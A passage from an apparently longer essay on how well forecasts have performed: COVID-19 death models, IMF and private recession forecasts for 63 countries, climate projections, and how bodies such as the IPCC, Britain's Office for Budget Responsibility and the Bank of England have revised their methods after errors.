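John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, and his colleagues argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their list of reasons, which includes poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting. They were writing mainly about early forecasts, some of which helped to justify lockdowns.

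The statistician Nassim Taleb and two colleagues replied that single-number forecasts are the wrong thing to judge when an outcome could be enormously worse than expected. They argued that the case for precaution rests on how bad the worst outcomes could be. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* answers a similar attack by the Harvard professor Vikram Patel with another common defence, that the largest predicted death tolls came from model runs that assumed no intervention, and that dire predictions can themselves change behaviour.

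That defence works for a projection published with clearly stated assumptions. It doesn't work for forecasts of what would actually happen, which the Forecast Hub explicitly asked teams to provide. Only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues tested assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, found that such changes made forecasts less accurate, but a team that promises a forecast should widen its range to allow for them. Taleb's argument may justify acting early under great uncertainty, but it gives no reason to trust a model's numbers.

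### How many recessions did economists see coming?

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth between 1992 and 2014. It used both the average of private forecasters and the official forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It defined a recession as any year of negative growth, and found 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years.

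| Forecast made in | Recessions forecast, private | False alarms, private | Recessions forecast, IMF | False alarms, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 81 | 24 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 113 | 27 |

Private forecasts made in April of the year before were right about whether there would be a recession 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than if they had never predicted one (88.3%). Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts had the same problem. On Peirce's measure, the economists' forecasts score only 0.03. Forecasts made in April of the year being forecast score 0.53, about the same as Finley's, but by then the year has already begun.

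The forecasts still contained a little information. A recession followed 5 of the 13 private forecasts that predicted one (38%), compared with 11% of the other forecasts.

Missing nearly every recession doesn't by itself prove that the forecasters did badly, because a single growth figure can't express a small risk. If a forecast of 3% growth has a typical error of 2.5 percentage points and errors follow a bell curve, it implies about a 12% chance of a recession, which is how often recessions occurred. Judging forecasts only by recession years also creates the forecaster's dilemma, since even ideal forecasts would look too optimistic in the years that turned out worst.

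Forecasters' slowness to revise is harder to excuse. As a recession approached, they lowered their figures in small steps, and one cut tended to follow another. A forecaster who can predict next month's cut should make it now. An and colleagues found the same slowness in ordinary years. Forecasters also missed booms, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. This suggests that they were generally reluctant or unable to forecast large departures from normal, rather than simply optimistic. The private and official forecasts were almost identical, so a government would have gained very little by consulting both.

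A separate count over a longer period had a similar result. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns, even by the spring of the year in which they occurred.

Over-optimistic forecasts may do harm. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) found that countries were more likely to have recessions and budget problems later if the IMF had been too optimistic about them. Its statistical method is meant to separate the effect of the optimism from other causes, but such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

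### Trends, ranges, policies and turning points

The records support different uses.

| Forecast | Reference | Amount of evidence | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature over decades | No change | 17 projections, one planet | The direction and rough size of the trend |
| Regional rainfall over decades | Observed trends, with known inputs | Many regions, one history | Little about amounts in one place |
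| COVID-19 deaths over a few weeks | Latest weekly figure | 28 models, a few waves | The ensemble's central forecast and range |
| COVID-19 under scenarios, over months | None needed to check the ranges | 16 rounds | A range, while the assumptions hold |
| Growth a year ahead | Never a recession | 153 recessions, many at the same time | No reliable warning of turning points |

Forcing has pushed global temperature in the same direction for fifty years, and fluctuations around that trend have partly cancelled out. A recession or a new wave of infections is a change of direction, so a method that mostly extends recent conditions will miss it.

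None of these records shows whether a model can rank policies, which governments often want models to do. Suppose a model projects 8,000 deaths if everyone is offered a booster vaccine and 10,000 if only older people are. The government chooses the second policy and 10,500 people die. The second projection was close, but nobody can observe how many would have died under the first policy.

A model can also rank policies correctly even when its forecasts are very wrong. If a new variant doubled deaths under both policies, both projections would be half the actual number, but offering boosters to everyone would still be better. So a model's forecasting record, good or bad, doesn't show how well it ranks policies. Better evidence would come from comparing similar places that chose different policies, or from trials like the one with farmers in Telangana.

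### What forecasters do with their errors

Publishing errors helps most when it leads someone to change the forecasts, as the IPCC did with its 2021 projections. Some of the newest models simulated warming that was far too fast and matched past temperatures poorly. The IPCC had averaged all the models in earlier reports, but this time it in effect gave more weight to those that performed better. The corrected projections fit past temperatures well partly because the IPCC used those temperatures to make the correction, so only later years can test them. So far, temperatures from 2023 to 2025 have been above the central estimate but generally within the projected range.

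*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 models of COVID-19 deaths, weighting each by how well its past ranges had performed. This ensemble was better calibrated than the CDC's, but the CDC's gave narrower ranges. Weighting by performance is therefore worth trying, but it depends on the future resembling the past, and a new variant can make last season's best model unreliable.

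A public record is also more useful if it includes comparisons in which the models did badly. RealClimate keeps a page, updated in January 2026, that compares model projections with observations. It includes temperatures several kilometres above the tropics, where most model runs have warmed too much, according to Simpson and colleagues.

In economics, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the government's budget, has a legal duty to assess its own accuracy every year. It repeatedly forecast that productivity growth would return to its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, and each time it was too optimistic. After several years of these errors, it said in its October 2017 review of its forecasts that it would lower its assumption about productivity growth, and it did so the next month.

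After badly underestimating inflation, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He reported in 2024 that the Bank's accuracy had worsened, but that other central banks had done no better on the whole. Among other changes, he recommended that the Bank publish more alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which show a range of probabilities around each forecast. Scenarios may make the Bank's thinking clearer, but without fan charts outsiders would lose the probabilities they need to check its calibration.
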